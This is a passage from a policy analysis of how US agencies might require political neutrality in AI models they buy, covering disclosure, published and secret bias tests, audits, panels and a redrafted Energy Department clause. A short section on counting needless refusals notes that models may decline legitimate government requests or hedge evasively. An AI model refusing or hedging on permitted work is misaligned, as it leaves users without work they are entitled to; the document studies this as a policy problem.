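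The main advantage of disclosure is that no official has to define neutrality. Developers also don't have to take a position on whether their own models are biased, because they only publish system prompts that already exist. Rozenshtein, who thinks the government may reasonably ask for weak neutrality, hoped Executive Order 14319 would lead Google and OpenAI to publish their system prompts, as Anthropic and xAI already did.

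But a customer can't tell from a system prompt how a model will behave. A developer could publish a balanced prompt and introduce a slant during post-training. Public Knowledge and its co-signers themselves cite research describing contradictory findings on what system prompts can achieve.

A process duty requires the developer to do certain work without guaranteeing a result. GSA's March draft, for example, required contractors to run "continuous improvement processes" for detecting and reducing bias, and to check outputs regularly against verified factual sources. This is fairer than requiring a guarantee, because a company controls how carefully it tests but not every sentence its model writes. But a company can complete every step and file the reports without making its model any less slanted.

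GSA kept this duty in its June draft, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a company adapting someone else's model can't change the underlying weights. Read literally, the draft would have made each such company maintain a special government version of a commercial model. The Coalition wanted the duty to cover only what the contractor configures, and it wanted contractors to be able to show due diligence with documents that developers already publish, including security certifications. That would save small companies a lot of work, but security certifications don't show whether a model is politically slanted.

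### Published tests

A pass mark gives developers a number to aim for. The Coalition asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" with "objective, testable criteria" or an established evaluation framework, but it didn't propose any criteria or a framework. China's national standard shows that a government can publish pass marks for political content.

Public Knowledge and its co-signers think benchmarks aren't ready to become legal requirements. One review they cite found that benchmark papers often didn't define what they measured, or used a contested definition, and rarely ran statistical tests. The signers would rather use benchmarks to check claims that developers choose to make. If a company advertised that its model treated 95% of prompt pairs evenly, the FTC could ask for the results, though this wouldn't affect a company that made no claim.

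The main danger of a published test is that developers will train their models on the questions. Suppose a model treats 75% of prompt pairs evenly and the pass mark is 90%. Its developer trains it to handle every published pair perfectly, and nothing else about the model changes. If the agency keeps a share $h$ of the questions hidden, the model's overall score, $S$, is:

$$S = (1 - h) \times 1 + h \times 0.75 = 1 - 0.25h$$

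The model scores 100% if the agency publishes every question, and it still passes if a third of them are hidden. It fails only when the hidden share $h$ is above 0.4. An agency can avoid this problem by scoring the hidden questions separately, because the model would get about 75% on those no matter how many others the agency published.

The gap between the two scores is also informative. If a model passed 97% of 500 published pairs and 85% of 500 hidden ones, the 12-point gap would be almost seven times its standard error, too large to be luck. A gap between 95% and 92% would be less than twice its standard error and would prove little. The agency would need to divide the pairs into published and hidden sets at random, because otherwise the hidden ones might be harder.

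Training a model for a test can also improve its behaviour outside the test. Phan and colleagues' small model improved even on prompts worded quite differently from its training material, which is what an agency would want. But an agency that publishes its entire test can't distinguish that kind of improvement from memorisation.

### Secret tests

A developer that doesn't know the test questions has to make its model behave well in general. Another strength of GSA's March draft was that the government would test each system "as deployed and configured for government users". That test would reveal a slant that an integrator had added through a system prompt, which the developer's own published scores would not.

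The questions are hard to keep secret, however. The March draft required contractors to supply the tools for running the government's benchmarks on their live systems, so the questions would have passed through the suppliers' computers. The draft prohibited suppliers from training on the questions, but an agency would still be wise to change them often.

A secret test also brings back the uncertainty a pass mark is supposed to remove. The developer has to guess what officials count as slanted and leave a safety margin. Nobody outside the government would know if nearly all the questions tested for progressive bias. GSA's June draft offered a partial remedy. According to Crowell & Moring, the government would have had to give a contractor enough information, under confidentiality protections, to understand a finding against it and fix the problem. But its competitors would have learned nothing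 from the case.

An agency could get most of the benefits of both designs by publishing the topics, scoring rules, pass mark and a large practice set, while keeping the actual test questions secret. It could release those questions a year later and write new ones. Developers would know what to aim for, and outsiders could eventually check whether the questions were fair. The agency would have to pay for a new test every year, and a biased test could do damage for a year before outsiders saw it.

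### Officials, auditors and panels

Contracting officers judge models case by case under the Energy Department's clause, and the FTC judges deception the same way. An official can consider circumstances that a test doesn't cover, such as whether an employee wanted a one-sided draft. Case-by-case judgment works best when the company wrote the promise it is being held to. ACT (2026), the trade group for smaller technology companies, supports FTC action against a company that says its system faithfully pursues a stated objective but knowingly sells something materially different.

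The same discretion makes this the design most open to abuse. Rozenshtein warned that officials might use purchasing as "a cudgel" against companies they considered too left-wing, although he found the order's principles mostly desirable. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw its draft, arguing that the draft aligns the agency with a political agenda. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) is critical of state AI laws, as the administration is, but calls the draft a potential "Pandora's Box". It recommends that the FTC address the burdens states place on interstate commerce while Congress writes a national framework.

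The FTC could make its approach more predictable by writing a binding rule. Sayyed argues that only Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, the agency's slow formal procedure for consumer-protection rules, could produce the binding and preemptive effects claimed in the draft. Public Knowledge and its co-signers suspect that the vagueness serves a purpose, because cautious developers may do voluntarily what the FTC would otherwise have to require "by rule, with a record, subject to challenge". They believe that even a formal rule on the accuracy of AI speech would be unconstitutional.

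Senator Hawley's 2019 social media bill used something close to a mixed-party panel, requiring four FTC commissioners to vote to certify a platform as politically neutral. The law lets no party hold more than three of the five seats, so every certification would have needed support from outside the largest party. That makes the rule hard for one party to abuse on its own. But two commissioners could have blocked a neutral platform, and the FTC could not have certified any platform with only two members voting, as in its 2–0 vote on its AI draft in July 2026.

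A better panel would find a violation only if members from different parties agreed, so a deadlocked panel would find no violation. Stray's surveys could also replace the politicians with ordinary people from each side.

Senator Blackburn's proposal instead relies on auditors for high-risk systems. An auditor can examine training records and internal tests that customers never see. Deciding who hires the auditor is difficult, because a developer would look for a lenient one and an official might look for a hostile one. Audits also burden small companies the most. If an audit cost $100,000, that would be 5% of a $2 million order but only 0.05% of a $200 million agreement.

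### Letting users choose

Executive Order 14319 and the Energy Department's clause already exempt viewpoints that users request, and a law could make offering users a choice of viewpoints the main requirement. A developer might have to offer progressive, conservative and evidence-only settings, for example, and label each one clearly. Neither the government nor the developer would then have to decide where the political centre is. A small developer could probably create the settings with system prompts, at little cost.

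The drawback is that people tend to prefer models that agree with them, so the settings could leave everyone more certain and less informed. A developer could also write a weak version of the side it disliked. Many people never change a setting, so the model still needs a default for them. The design suits the public better than it suits agencies, because an employee who answers letters from citizens of every party shouldn't choose the politics of the replies.

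### Features that can be added to any design

**Cure periods.** GSA's June draft gave contractors a chance to fix a violation but set no deadline. The Coalition suggested 30 or 60 calendar days from written notice. Either is long enough to rewrite a system prompt but may be too short to retrain a model. A developer that can easily correct its first mistake has less reason to over-comply, but also less reason to look for mistakes before someone complains.

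**Penalty caps.** GSA's June draft had each contracting officer set the cap. The Coalition complained that companies couldn't then assess the risk while preparing their bids, and it asked for a standard cap or a set method of calculating one. A cap that is too low may also lead a very uncertain firm to take no precautions.

A **safe harbour** lists circumstances in which a company can't be held liable. The Coalition wanted one for contractors whose model provider refuses to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. This would protect small integrators from penalties for things they can't control. It could also mean nobody is held responsible for a slanted base model, since the developer often has no contract with the government.

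The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents federal contractors, also asked for a phased timetable. It called the rules on passing contract duties down to open-weight developers unworkable and asked GSA to fix them. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is using it.

**Written reasons and appeal.** Written reasons help other developers only if the government publishes them, perhaps with trade secrets removed. Federal contract law already lets a supplier appeal a contracting officer's final decision to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or to the Court of Federal Claims within a year. But an agency issues no such decision when it simply lets a contract lapse.

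**Sunset dates.** A sunset date would do more good in the contract clauses than in M-26-04, because signed clauses outlast the memorandum. The neutrality terms could lapse after two years unless the agency published its test results and explained why it still needed the terms. An expiry date just after an election would give a new administration an easy chance to redefine neutrality.

**Counting needless refusals.** A limit on refusals, like the one in China's standard, removes a developer's easiest way to avoid political risk. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record the government-relevant requests that commercial models decline, and an agency could use such records to set a realistic limit. The experiments on Chinese models suggest that developers may respond by having their models hedge, so graders would have to mark down evasive answers too.

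Of these features, published reasons and a count of needless refusals would probably improve the current American clauses most, because no clause has either and both would be easy to add. But neither would help much if the clause still didn't define what the model has to do.

### Redrafting one sentence

The Energy Department's clause is in force and contains a good candidate for redrafting. Contractors must ensure that a system's default responses do not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, ideology or point of view. The clause requires tests for this but has no pass mark. The department could replace the sentence with this one:

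> The test consists of 1,000 pairs of requests to summarise or assess a document. The requests in each pair are identical except that one attributes the document to a Democrat and the other to a Republican. The number of pairs in which the system serves the Democratic version better shall be within 50 of the number in which it serves the Republican version better. The system shall refuse no more than 100 of the 2,000 requests.

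The department would also have to publish grading instructions that define "serves better", for example as giving a fuller summary or making fewer hostile remarks. The requests don't ask for a viewpoint, so they test default behaviour, unlike most existing prompt pairs. Because both versions contain the same document, a developer can't defend unequal treatment by saying the evidence favoured one side.

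The limit of 50 defines "systematically". A model that treats 10% of pairs unevenly will almost never fail if those errors favour each party equally often. If it favours one party by three percentage points overall, it will fail about 2% of the time. At five points it will fail about half the time, and at eight it will pass only about once in a thousand tests. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so each pair should use a different document.

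The new sentence covers much less than the old one. It protects the two main parties but not libertarians, socialists, religious groups or any ideology that doesn't follow party lines. It counts one outrageous answer the same as one summary with a slightly cooler tone. A model that leaves the same inconvenient study out of every answer would pass because it treats both versions alike. The model that adds a paragraph encouraging under-represented applicants to every job advertisement would also pass, although it was the clearest problem under the old wording.

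The department could keep the old sentence for cases like these but change what happens when a supplier breaks it. An official who objected to the job advertisements could require a corrective plan, with written reasons. The department could withhold payment or end the contract only if the supplier failed a count.
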